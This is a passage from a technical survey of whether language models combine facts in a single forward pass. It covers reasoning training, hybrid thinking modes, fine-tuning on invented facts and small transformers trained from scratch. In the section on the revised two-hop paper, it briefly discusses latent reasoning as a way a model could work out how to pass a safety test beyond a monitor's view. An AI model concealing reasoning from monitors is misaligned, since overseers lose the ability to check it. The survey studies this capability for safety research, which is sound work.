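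The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran the sums on a compressed copy of Kimi K2 that stores each weight in four bits, which may have reduced its accuracy. They did check that filler still helps after compression. K2 also got an easier version of the equations than DeepSeek V3, so K2.5's result on that task is comparable with K2's only if K2.5 got the easier version too.

A more serious problem is that K2.5 received other training besides reasoning training. Moonshot AI continued its pretraining, with images as well as text, before the reinforcement learning. K2.5 also has a non-thinking mode, signaled by an empty thinking block, so Moonshot AI presumably trained it to answer directly. The improvement could come from the extra pretraining, the practice at direct answers, the reasoning training, or any mixture of them.

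The closed models don't show such a clear gain. On both sets of problems, GPT-5.1, which had reasoning training, scores about the same as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which did not. Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first model with an extended thinking mode, solved only about 19 more of the 907 competition problems than Sonnet 3.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Qwen3-235B, which had reasoning training, and DeepSeek V3, which did not, score about the same on the arithmetic problems.

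The comparisons range from no change to a gain of about 12 points, and none shows that reasoning training makes immediate answers worse. A strong effect in either direction would probably have changed the score between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, but the score stayed the same. Something else in GPT-5.1, such as a smaller network, could still have cancelled out an effect. Greenblatt's Opus result doesn't settle whether the training has an effect, because both Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 have had it.

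### Skipping the thinking block

Many studies compare reasoning models with their thinking switched off. Most of them don't test latent reasoning, because the model still writes out a solution, though their results can look like strong evidence of it.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek made by training a Qwen model on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers filled the model's thinking block with one sentence stating that the thinking was over. On two collections of formal theorems, the model did as well this way as with its full thinking, using less than a third of the tokens. On competition mathematics and programming, it did worse on a single attempt but caught up when the researchers counted a problem as solved if any of up to 64 attempts was right.

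Limiting the number of tokens favoured the shorter replies. With about 700 tokens on problems from the AMC school competition, the model got 51.3% right without thinking and 28.9% with it. The researchers forced the model to give a final answer when it reached the limit, so many of the lower scores come from unfinished thinking.

A model that skips the thinking block goes straight to a step-by-step solution, and 700 tokens is plenty for an ordinary derivation. Ma and colleagues show that the long exploratory phase, with its false starts and revisions, is often unnecessary. On the programming problems, removing the block barely reduced the token count, because the model wrote about as much in its reply instead.

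The study also tested Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but only ordinary training in following instructions. With the thinking skipped, the DeepSeek version still did much better on the formal theorems, the programming problems and the harder AIME competition. On the AMC problems and an Olympiad collection, the ordinary model came close when it had many attempts. Training on written reasoning therefore improved the short solutions as well as the long ones. These scores don't establish whether it also improved the work done inside a single pass.

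*AdaptThink* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to choose whether to think before answering. It similarly found that skipping the thinking works as well or better on simple problems, and that long thinking helps mainly on hard ones. A benchmark of easy problems will therefore show almost no loss when a tester turns thinking off, and a reader could mistake that for a large latent ability.

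Models sometimes keep thinking after being told to skip it. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes three kinds of reply that Zhu and colleagues saw after giving this instruction. Some replies gave the answer directly, some began thinking again and closed the new passage with a second end marker, and some resumed thinking without any marker. The last kind causes testers the most trouble, because software that looks for markers will count it as an immediate answer.

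*When to Continue Thinking* (2025) deliberately uses this tendency, training models to answer easy questions briefly and to resume their reasoning on hard ones. The paper calls the recovered steps "implicit" and the ability behind them "latent", but the result is a longer written answer. Some papers that turn up in a search for latent reasoning use "latent" in this way.

### Models with two modes

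Several companies now offer hybrid thinking, in which the user can turn a model's thinking on or off. Qwen3, for example, switches modes when the user adds a short command to the prompt. Developers usually produce the two modes by fine-tuning the model on a mixture of long reasoned answers and short direct ones, with a different command for each kind.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a similarly sized model from the previous generation that has no thinking mode. On 500 problems from MATH, Qwen3 got 82.9% right in its no-thinking mode, and the older model got 59.9%. On the 2024 AIME problems the scores were 24.0% and 6.7%, and on graduate-level science questions they were 47.9% and 30.2%.

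Qwen3 wrote more than the older model to get those scores. Its no-thinking answers to the AIME problems averaged about 4,060 tokens, compared with 1,730 for the older model. On the MATH problems, Qwen3 used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times in no-thinking mode, while the older model never used them. A third model, used as a judge, found written reasoning in at least 92% of the no-thinking answers from three sizes of Qwen3.

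At least one of the prompts told the model to reason step by step, so a written solution followed instructions. The reflective words are better evidence than the written solutions that behavior from the thinking mode had carried over into the non-thinking mode.

*Path-Lock Expert* (2026), from the same research group, draws a similar conclusion about released hybrid models, describing their no-thinking mode as a softened form of thinking. Changes to the training reduced the leakage but did not remove it. The paper's remedy is to change the architecture so that the user's chosen mode determines which part of the network handles the whole reply, and the two modes no longer share all their weights.

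### Training one model three ways

Wang and colleagues also ran the most controlled of these experiments. They fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, each on 80,000 mathematics examples. One copy was trained only on long reasoned answers, one only on short answers, and one on a mixture. Because the copies started from the same network and used the same amount of data, the experiment avoids the largest confounds in the comparison between Kimi K2 and K2.5.

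The version trained only on short answers solved 53.1% of the MATH problems, averaging 430 tokens per answer. The mixed version, in its no-thinking mode, solved 77.4%, but it averaged 2,971 tokens and used reflective words more than 64,000 times in total. Most of that gain probably comes from written reasoning. On the AIME problems, the mixed version wrote shorter answers (854 tokens) and scored 5%, against 2.3% for the short-answer version. Both scores are too close to zero to support a conclusion.

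The team then looked for training methods that keep the no-thinking answers short. Four things helped:

- more training data, up to 140,000 examples
- reasoned and short answers taken from different questions
- a moderately larger share of short answers
- teaching the model to reason first and adding the short answers afterwards

The researchers suspect that when a model trains on both kinds of example together, the long ones with reasoning dominate and the model learns the short format poorly. They did not test this explanation.

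A recipe that used more data and put reasoning first cut the no-thinking answers on the MATH problems from 1,086 tokens to 586. Reflective words fell from 5,917 to 522, while accuracy stayed at about 63%. Now that the answers are of ordinary length, they can be used to examine whether reasoning training made the model better or worse at answering briefly.

The model trained with the recipe scores 63.6%, ten points above the version trained only on short answers, though that version trained on less data and wrote somewhat less. The recipe's score is still 12 points below the 75.4% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as Alibaba released it. The reasoning examples can't be the whole cause of that loss, because the version trained without any of them fell even further. Fine-tuning on the short mathematics answers also seems to cause some of it.

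The same recipe gave different results again with two other models. Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same as its released version on the MATH problems (49.9% and 49.5%), while Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, dropped from 80.0% to 67.8%. On science and technology questions from a general knowledge test, Phi-4 gained about two points and Llama lost nearly three.

The measurements are also not stable enough for these comparisons. The paper gives the released Qwen2.5 model 59.9% on the MATH problems in one place and 75.4% in another. It reports both 77.4% with 2,971 tokens and 63.2% with 1,086 tokens for training on 80,000 mixed examples. It is also inconsistent about whether the three versions started from the plain pretrained model or the instruction-tuned one. Because the two baseline figures differ by 15 points, the apparent loss of 12 could as easily be a gain of four.

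### Answers that come before the reasoning

*R-Log* (2025) trains language models to analyse computer logs, the records that software keeps of its own operation. One version comes closer to a test without written steps because its training examples put the answer before the reasoning, the reverse of the usual order. The model learned to answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation could not help it reach the answer, and the researchers could stop it as soon as the answer was complete.

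This version was somewhat less accurate than the one that reasons first, but it ran nearly five times as fast and still did significantly better than LogLM, an earlier model for the same work. Accuracy dropped most when the model had to explain what a log entry meant, where a small detail such as "1ms" can change the answer and is easy to miss without going through the entry step by step.

Reasoning training may therefore improve answers that a model gives without first writing out its reasoning. But log analysis is a narrow field, and LogLM differs from the R-Log models in more than the reasoning. Some answers are also whole sentences, which the model produces over many forward passes.

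DeepSeek's models would allow a cleaner test than Kimi K2 and K2.5, which differ in pretraining. DeepSeek built both V3 and its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network and published the weights of both. A tester could give the two models Greenblatt's expressions and accept only the number as an answer. The models would still differ in parts of their fine-tuning other than the reasoning training.

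## Fictional facts taught to existing models

Comparisons between released models always leave some doubt about what each model was trained on. Balesni and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning existing models on facts about fictional people, so the answers could not have appeared in the pretraining data. The first version of their paper, posted in November 2024 as *The Two-Hop Curse*, reported complete failure. After later experiments went better, the researchers revised the paper and retitled it *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

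### Invented couples

The dataset has 693 triplets, each with a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The names are odd because the researchers chose words that Llama 3 reads as a single token, so the model needs only one forward pass to answer.

For every triplet, the models trained on both single facts in the form of questions with answers. For 450 triplets they also trained on the two-hop question (where was Russ's spouse born?), once with a written chain of thought and once with the bare answer, which gave them a chance to learn how to combine two facts. The researchers held back the two-hop questions about the other 243 triplets for the test. They worded each question in 30 ways, because earlier studies had found that paraphrases help a model learn the fact itself and not just one sentence. The total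 was:

(450 × 4 × 30) + (243 × 2 × 30) = 68,580 training examples

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this material. All four learned the individual facts and did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, though GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Accuracy can miss partial progress, since a model might move the right city from the bottom of its ranking to third place and still get no credit. For the two open models, the researchers therefore also tracked the loss, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. Throughout training, it was nearly identical to the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions, so the models did not even slightly favour the right city. Llama's immediate answers also stayed at chance in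 further runs where the researchers left out the written chains of thought or all the two-hop examples.

### Two failed remedies

The failure could come from storage order, as in the example of John Lennon's wife. To test this, the researchers trained Llama in stages, changing only certain layers in each, so that the marriages went into earlier layers than the birthplaces. The loss on immediate answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance, and the model got worse at single facts and at written answers. The wrong storage order is therefore at most part of the problem.

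The researchers also tried to make the network represent the bridge entity partway through the pass. They added a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_LM + c × L_aux

Here L_LM is the ordinary loss on the text, L_aux measures how badly the intermediate activations represent the spouse, and c is the weight given to L_aux. One version of L_aux used the logit lens, which decodes intermediate activations into words as if they were the network's final output, and penalised the network when the result was not "Hay". The other version compared the activations with the input embedding of "Hay", the vector that represents the word when it enters the network.

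On the training questions, L_aux fell to zero, so the network represented the right spouse midway. On the held-out questions it did not, and immediate answers did not improve. The network had apparently memorised which spouse to represent for each training question rather than learned to look the spouse up. The researchers also note that the remedy trains the network to represent Hay but does not directly train it to use Hay to find a birthplace.

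### Facts that did combine

In the next experiment, the researchers put both facts of a triplet in the same training document, with the marriage first. Llama then answered some of the held-out two-hop questions correctly at once. Adding a sentence about the couple's heights and love of climbing made little difference. Accuracy fell when facts about three other couples separated the two facts, and with ten couples it dropped to chance, though the loss was still better than chance.

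These successes may not involve a middle step. When Russ and Showing appear in one document, the network can learn to associate them directly, as the researchers acknowledge. A reader suggested comparing the scores with those of a model that just picks one of the cities in the document, and the researchers agreed they should have done this. The reader then reran the version with three other couples and got about 25% on one run, compared with about 5% in the paper. Picking one of the document's four cities at random would also be right 25% of the time, though the reader took the result as a sign of real two-hop reasoning.

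Llama could also combine the facts without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained them, mixed with ten other triplets in random order. This agrees with Greenblatt's results on tables in the prompt.

The strongest evidence comes from combining invented facts with real ones. Balesni and colleagues wrote 17 small datasets of about 20 facts each, linking fictional people to real things, and fine-tuned Llama on them. For example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama had learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala, and the fine-tuning data never mentioned him. To name the creator of Nadia's favourite language without writing out the steps, the network has to get from her name to Scala, and from Scala to Odersky, in one forward pass. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt,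 2024) uses a similar design.

Llama correctly answered more than 99% of the questions about the invented facts and about 65% of those about the real facts. It got roughly 20% of the two-hop questions right without writing any steps. Since the second fact in each question was a real one, and it knew only about 65% of those, it probably combined the facts in about three out of ten cases where it knew both. The results varied a lot between types of question.

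Balesni and colleagues say that no shortcut could produce a score above chance here. That seems right for the programming languages but less certain for some other datasets. For example, the fictional Nadia Virtanen was born in Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, so a model could guess answers about her country of birth from her name alone.

### From a claimed inability to a warning

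In the first version of the paper, the researchers conjectured that language models might lack a general ability to combine separately learned facts. They compared this to the reversal curse, an earlier finding that a model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may not be able to say who the first woman in space was. They suspected that models succeeded on real questions because the facts had appeared together in training. They added that such a limit could make AI agents easier to monitor.

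The result with Scala ruled out the general claim. The researchers had run a clean experiment with capable models, several remedies and a sensitive measure, but its result did not apply to facts from pretraining. In the revised version, they warn that an artificial test can miss an ability that models have, and that a test on real facts can make them appear to have one they lack.

They also became cautious about using two-hop questions as a stand-in for dangerous reasoning. A model that is working out how to pass a safety test may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, so it wouldn't have to recall trivia. They recommended testing whole agents on harmful tasks while a monitor reads their reasoning. A reader objected that simple experiments still help to show where models differ from people, and the authors conceded that they might have over-corrected after their surprising results.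 A later reading list, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), calls Greenblatt's posts on multi-hop reasoning a notable update on past work and recommends reading them first.

### Why new facts behave differently

The revised paper attributes the failure to the bridge entity's two roles, which fine-tuning teaches separately. The network learns from "Russ's spouse is Hay" to produce activations that lead to the output "Hay", and from "Hay was born in Showing" to start from "Hay" as a word in the text. To answer a two-hop question immediately, it must start the second lookup from the activations produced by the first, which may have the wrong form. Writing "Hay" out avoids the problem by putting the word in the text.

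The difficulty with this explanation is that Llama could sometimes go on to Odersky even though it had also learned about Nadia's favourite language with "Scala" as the output. When a reader asked about this, the authors said they had no good explanation. Differences in learning rate, number of training rounds and paraphrasing did not account for it. The authors guessed that a network may need training on many facts about an entity, with the entity sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, before its representation works in both roles. Another reader suggested that two facts would not lead a model to form a concept of Hay, whereas it already has a concept of Scala that links many facts.

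A third reader described related experiments in which a network could combine two invented facts only if it had already seen each of them, in the same position, in another two-hop question. Learning to combine facts took about twice as many parameters as learning the facts alone, as if the network had to store each one twice. This fits Balesni and colleagues' result, since their held-out facts never appeared in any two-hop question.

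The follow-up *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) supports the idea that the two forms don't match. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer to be produced, while the second hop needs it as an entity. When they stored facts in the form the second hop needs, the model combined them more often than it combined facts it already knew. If that result holds up, the curse comes from how fine-tuning stores facts, and the forward pass can combine them.

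A simpler remedy is to have a model draw inferences from the facts before fine-tuning. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models can draw more inferences from facts in the prompt than from the same facts learned through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data also included inferences that a model had drawn from the facts in its prompt. Because this method trains the model on conclusions as well as facts, the improvement does not show that the model got better at combining facts on its own.

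### Where a new fact is stored

Feng and colleagues studied where in the network fine-tuning stores a new fact, and whether the model can use that fact as either the first or the second step of its reasoning. They taught OLMo-7B facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", then tested whether it would say that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese. In a second dataset, the new fact was needed for the second step. The model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

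They ranked all the possible answers by the probability the model gave each one and measured the average position of the right answer, counting the top as 0. They then repeated the fine-tuning with some layers fixed.

| Layers kept fixed | New fact in the first hop | New fact in the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.1 | 6.6 |
| All (no learning) | 9.25 | 9.5 |

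The model learned the single facts perfectly unless all its layers were held fixed. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore stores a fact in both early and late layers, and the network uses the early copy for the first hop and the late copy for the second. Since normal training already puts new facts in usable places, it is less surprising that rearranging the storage did not help Balesni and colleagues. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* later also found two routes to a fine-tuned fact, one at the tokens that name the entity and one at the last token before the answer.

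Ranking is a lenient measure, and the models often combined the facts only at certain learning rates. Feng and colleagues concentrated on the rates where this worked most reliably, so their results show what a network can do with a new fact rather than what usually happens.

They also asked how a network learns to use newly learned facts. They hypothesised that it learns this when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it already knows, because it can then predict the consequence by looking up the stored fact and processing it. If the consequence comes before the fact, the network can only memorise the consequence. To test this, they gave cities random animals and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger" if Tokyo's animal is the tiger. Models that saw the "dax" facts first, or mixed with the "wug" sentences, could later infer the animals for new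 people from "dax" facts alone. Models that saw the "wug" sentences first did much worse, but did not fail completely.

The researchers then transferred this ability from one model to another. They trained a model on the facts, then on the consequences, and recorded how the second stage changed the weights. They added that change to a copy of the model that had learned different cities for the same 80 people. The average rank of the correct animal for the new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. When they instead added the change from training on the consequences alone, the average rank was 8.38. The change from the second stage therefore contained a reusable way to get from a person's city to an animal, along with some memorised answers.

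Training order does not seem to help, however, when both facts are invented. Balesni and colleagues recalled training on single facts first and two-hop examples afterwards, without success, and a reader who tried the same thing also failed. Feng and colleagues may have succeeded because their new people lived in cities from the earlier training, so the network had already practised the step from Tokyo to the tiger. Balesni and colleagues' training gave the network no practice in using Hay as a middle step.

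### Conclusions reached during training

A model can also learn something that no training document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". Each place had about 5,000 examples, all measured from cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The distances for City 50337 matched Paris, but no example included that name. Without writing any steps, the fine-tuned model answered questions about the place's country, name and typical food better than a baseline did.

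In another task, the researchers gave the model pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown function, such as 19 and 6, and the model could then define the function as dividing by three and rounding down. Models also learned from single coin flips whether a coin was biased. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they were compared. But the ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions.

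Evans uses the term out-of-context reasoning for reasoning that does not appear in the text, whether the model does it during training or in the forward pass. Treutlein and colleagues think that their models identified the places during training. When they put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the places, the coins and a logic task. A model that can't identify a city with the examples in its prompt is unlikely to do so by recalling them in one forward pass. The comparison is uneven, since fine-tuning used far more examples, but raising the number in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped.

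A model's layers limit how many reasoning steps fit into one pass, but training consists of many passes, each of which changes the weights. Once the weights link City 50337 to Paris, asking which country the city is in is an ordinary two-hop question, however much evidence it took to establish the link. A model with a low hop limit may therefore still have reached complicated conclusions during training. Treutlein and colleagues were concerned that a developer could remove a dangerous fact from the training data but leave enough indirect evidence for the model to infer it.

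Models can also reach such conclusions about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes earlier work in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code. The models could then state that the code they wrote was insecure.

Experiments with five models in *Generalization or Hallucination* suggest that models learn to associate concepts whether or not one causes the other, and that this leads them to draw both correct and false inferences from new facts.

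Models also generalize better from some of the facts they know than from others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave each continent a random animal and taught models the animals for some of its places, without mentioning continents. A model that learned "crab" for Paris should then answer "crab" for Munich. The researchers tested 70 relations in 11 models. Within each model, success across relations correlated strongly (0.87 to 0.92) with how well a simple linear classifier could read the original answer, here the continent, from the model's activations before fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the names were and how large the relation was. A model may therefore reliably know that Munich is in Europe and still be unable to use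 that fact to learn something new.

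## Small transformers trained from scratch to combine facts

Outsiders can't see what most large models were trained on, so they can rarely say why a model can combine some facts but not others. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a small transformer from scratch on facts that a program generates. Because they know every training example, they can include some facts only on their own and others in combination as well, then test whether the difference matters.

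### Learning to combine long after memorising

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, generated 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity has 20 facts, each linking it to another entity chosen at random, for a total of 40,000. The entities are only symbols, but the paper illustrates the task with the familiar facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Given "Barack", "wife" and "born in", the network has to produce "1964" in a single forward pass.

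The researchers trained an eight-layer network, modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2, on all 40,000 single facts and on two-hop examples built from only 95% of them. That 95% are called the practised facts here, and the remaining 5%, which the network saw only singly, are called the isolated facts. (The papers call them in-distribution and out-of-distribution.) The main run had 273,600 two-hop examples, or 7.2 for every practised fact. That is well over a third of the combinations that the practised facts allow.

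After about 14,000 training steps, the network got more than 99% of its training examples right, but its accuracy on new combinations of practised facts had not exceeded 9.2%. Developers would ordinarily stop there, but the researchers kept training, and after roughly 50 times as many steps the network answered almost all the new combinations correctly. Researchers use the term "grokking" for when a network starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. Accuracy on combinations of two isolated facts stayed at zero, even after two million steps.

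Wang and colleagues explain the delay by how much the network has to store. A network that memorises everything needs about 313,600 entries, one for each single fact and each two-hop example. A network that looks up the answer in two steps needs at most 80,000, because it keeps one copy of the facts in its lower layers for first hops and another in its upper layers for second hops. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training usually includes weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights and so slowly favours the solution that stores less. Strengthening the weight decay made the network generalise sooner.

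If this is right, more two-hop examples per fact should shorten the delay by making memorising less efficient, and they did. With 18 examples per practised fact, which is nearly every possible combination, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished memorising. Adding more entities while keeping the ratio fixed made no difference. The delay therefore seems to come from having few two-hop examples per fact, and a network with plenty of them can learn to combine facts without the delay.

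*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes part of this account. Wang and colleagues concluded that a network that has not yet grokked mostly ties the whole question to its answer and skips the middle step. The newer paper finds that such a network already follows the same internal path on practised facts as one that has grokked, and that a network can grok without forming the two-step lookup. It studied transformers that use the same weights in several layers, so each account may be right about its own kind of network.

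A simpler explanation for the failure on isolated facts is that training doesn't push the network to store a copy of a fact in its upper layers unless the fact serves as a second hop. An isolated fact is therefore missing from those layers when a second hop needs it. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with a task that needs no second hop, comparing two entities on an attribute such as age. The network can look up both ages in parallel in its lower layers and compare them in higher ones. After long training, it compared isolated facts as accurately as practised ones. Large models are likewise better at adding two recalled numbers than at chaining two lookups.

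### Which of the two facts has to be practised

A two-hop question combines two facts, each of which can be practised or isolated. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested all four combinations. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, from August 2026, repeated the test with an eight-layer network and the same amounts of data as Wang and colleagues' main run, then tried to fix the failures. The looped network in the last column passes text through the same four layers twice.

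| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | near 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | near 0% | 84% |

The ordinary network can learn to combine two facts when it has only seen the first one on its own, although it learns this much later than it learns to combine two practised facts. It can't do so when it has only seen the second fact on its own, even after 3.5 million training steps.

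Ye and colleagues picked some facts and removed every training example that used them as the second hop, while keeping the examples that used them as the first. The network failed on new questions that needed those facts second and did as well as before on everything else, so training on a fact as the first hop did not teach the network to use it as the second. The more often a fact came second in training, the sooner the network could use it in new questions.

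More surprisingly, a network that Ye and colleagues trained only on two-hop examples still learned to answer new combinations, though much later than a network that also saw the single facts. A model therefore does not have to learn facts first and then learn to join them, as is usually assumed.

### Why the upper layers can't look things up

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* attributes the failure to where in the network single facts are learned. When the network answers a one-hop question, such as Michelle's year of birth, the lower layers retrieve "1964" by about the fifth layer. The upper layers only convert that internal pattern into the output word, so training on single facts doesn't teach them to retrieve facts. In a two-hop question, the fifth layer holds "Michelle", and the upper layers must combine this with the relation "born in" to find the year. They can do this only for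 facts they learned from two-hop examples.

Two experiments support the account. In the first, the researchers used a linear formula to predict the network's final activations from those in the fifth layer. The formula worked almost perfectly for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only translate, but much less well for two-hop questions. In the second, they stopped the last position in the question from attending to the position before it, a few layers at a time. Blocking layers six to eight barely affected single facts but reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero, and blocking the lower layers had roughly the opposite effect.

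To give the upper layers the training they had lacked, the researchers fed the fifth layer's internal patterns for an entity and a relation straight into the sixth, and trained layers six to eight to produce the answer for each isolated fact. The network saw no new two-hop examples. Accuracy on questions that end with an isolated fact rose substantially after 7,750 steps, which took less than an hour, compared with 263 hours for the original training. This is good evidence that the network already had what it needed for the first hop. It also fits the finding that fine-tuned models combine a new fact better when researchers store it in the form the second hop needs.

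### Running the same layers twice

A looped network uses the same weights for its bottom four layers and its top four, so whatever it learns about finding Michelle's year of birth on the first run is available again on the second. This works only if the network's internal pattern for "Michelle" as the result of the first run is similar to its pattern for "Michelle" as a word in the text. Sharing the weights pushes training towards that match. The similarity between the two patterns for the middle entity, such as Michelle, was 0.81 in the looped network and almost exactly 0 in the ordinary one, on a scale where 1 means that the patterns point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

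Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights in this way improved results on isolated facts, though much more slowly than on practised facts. The size of the gain is uncertain. The table's 84% for two isolated facts comes from the paper's main results, but an appendix gives about 60% for the same design. Bigger looped networks did better, and one with only four layers got about 10%.

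The researchers also tested real facts from Wikidata, using 100 well-connected people and everything directly linked to them. Looped networks correctly answered 74–79% of questions that end with an isolated fact and 62–66% of those with two isolated facts. The paper cites earlier work in which a network trained to write out the middle entity got nearly 100% with two isolated facts. Writing out the middle entity, such as "Michelle", has the same effect as a loop, and it puts the entity in the form the layers handle best.

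The looped and ordinary networks in this experiment both apply eight layers to a question, but the looped one combines more facts with half as many separate weights. This gives some experimental support to the suggestion that looping helps GPT-6 Astra with hidden chains of reasoning beyond the benefit of extra depth.

### A hundred thousand invented people

All of these experiments except the Wikidata one use bare symbols. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used English sentences about 100,000 invented people. Each person has a birthday, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer, a city of work, one friend and one enemy. An example of a two-hop question is when somebody's friend was born. The researchers split the people into two groups so that each person's friend and enemy are in the same group as that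 person. Both groups have ordinary biographies in the pretraining text, but only one group also appears in sentences that combine two facts.

Without any combined sentences, the models got up to 97% of single facts right for the second group but answered about 1% of two-hop questions correctly, which is no better than guessing. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters all scored 1% on the two-hop questions. The researchers then tried nine ways of writing the combined sentences and fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the people in the first group. On questions about the rest of that group, the best mixture reached 76%. Accuracy on questions about people who had never appeared in combined sentences stayed at 1–2% under every format.

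The effect of the extra sentences depended on their wording. Sentences that named the friend left the first group at 2% accuracy. Sentences that left the name out raised accuracy to 54% in plain English and 71% in a compact database notation. Sentences that named the friend helped only when combined with sentences that didn't. Karmim and colleagues think that naming the friend encourages the model to learn each direct link, while leaving the name out matches what the question requires.

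But a sentence without the name also states the combined fact outright, so the model could have memorized the answer. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations specific to the people in those sentences rather than a general way of combining facts. The 76% is therefore weak evidence of two-step lookup, while the 1–2% is much stronger evidence of its absence, since no shortcut was available and the models mostly knew the single facts. Some formats did damage the models' memory for the second group's single facts, down to 37% in one case, but others left it at 82% or higher. The people in the second group are isolated in both hops, so the experiment can't show whether practice with the second fact alone would have been enough.

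### Practice without combinations

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, October 2026) suggests that a fact may not need to take part in a combination during training after all. The researchers kept an ordinary eight-layer network without loops and changed only the format of the training data. A two-hop question consists of a starting entity and two relations. A single fact has an entity and one relation, which sit one place earlier in the text than the parts of the second hop. The researchers showed the network each single fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, which moved its entity and relation to the second hop's places.

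With this addition the network learned to combine isolated facts completely, with no isolated fact in any two-hop example. Three variations show what it depended on:

- When only the isolated facts had the new format, the network still failed on them.
- When the practised facts and some of the isolated ones had it, the network improved only partly.
- When the researchers removed the two-hop examples, the network couldn't combine even practised facts.

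Venuto and Venuto hypothesise that the practised facts link real combinations to the placeholder format. Because these facts appear in both, the network would learn to treat the two alike, and then apply the same treatment to isolated facts in the placeholder format.

The result comes from a small and unusually dense set of facts, with 200 entities that each have all 20 relations. On a set the size of Wang and colleagues', accuracy on isolated facts rose much more slowly and had not reached 100% when training ended. Using the new format for only some of the isolated facts didn't help there. Still, the experiment shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to finish a chain with a fact that never appeared in a chain during training, but it needs some kind of practice with the fact in the right place.

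### The price of each further hop

Learning to answer two-hop questions does not teach a network to answer three-hop ones. In Karmim and colleagues' tests, accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2%, even for people who appeared in sentences that combined facts. Those sentences never went beyond two hops. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained networks directly on longer chains and counted how many examples they needed.

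The larger dataset has 500 people and 20 relations, such as instructor, teacher and advisor. The people are divided into five tiers of 100, and each relation links a person to someone one tier up, so a question that starts at the bottom can take up to four hops. A 12-layer GPT-2 network was trained on all the single facts and a share of the possible questions. The table gives the smallest number of training questions, among those tested, that brought accuracy on new questions above 80%.

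| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

Each additional hop multiplied the number of training questions the network needed by ten. Accuracy on four-hop questions jumped from 6.3% with one million training questions to 100% with two million. A network pretrained by OpenAI needed the same amounts of training data, and larger networks, tested on a smaller dataset, showed the same growth in the number of questions needed.

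The number of possible chains appears to be the cause. With 20 relations to choose from at each hop, there are 160,000 ways to string four of them together. When the researchers allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, 20,000 questions were enough for four-hop chains, although the network still had to connect four facts. The share of possible questions that the network needed actually fell, from a half to a quarter to an eighth. (Half may be too high for two hops, since the researchers tried no smaller number.)

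A network that learned two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, needed only 100,000 four-hop questions, or 232,000 examples in total, instead of two million. Mixing the same questions together from the start did not reduce the number of four-hop questions needed. Measurements inside the network suggest that the order helps because a network trained this way builds the early lookups in its lowest layers first and then adds the later ones on top, while a network trained only on four-hop questions has to build everything at once.

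Chains also cost layers. With the smaller dataset, a network needed three layers to exceed 90% on two hops, four layers for three hops and five for four. Yao and colleagues prove a lower bound that points the same way:

L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

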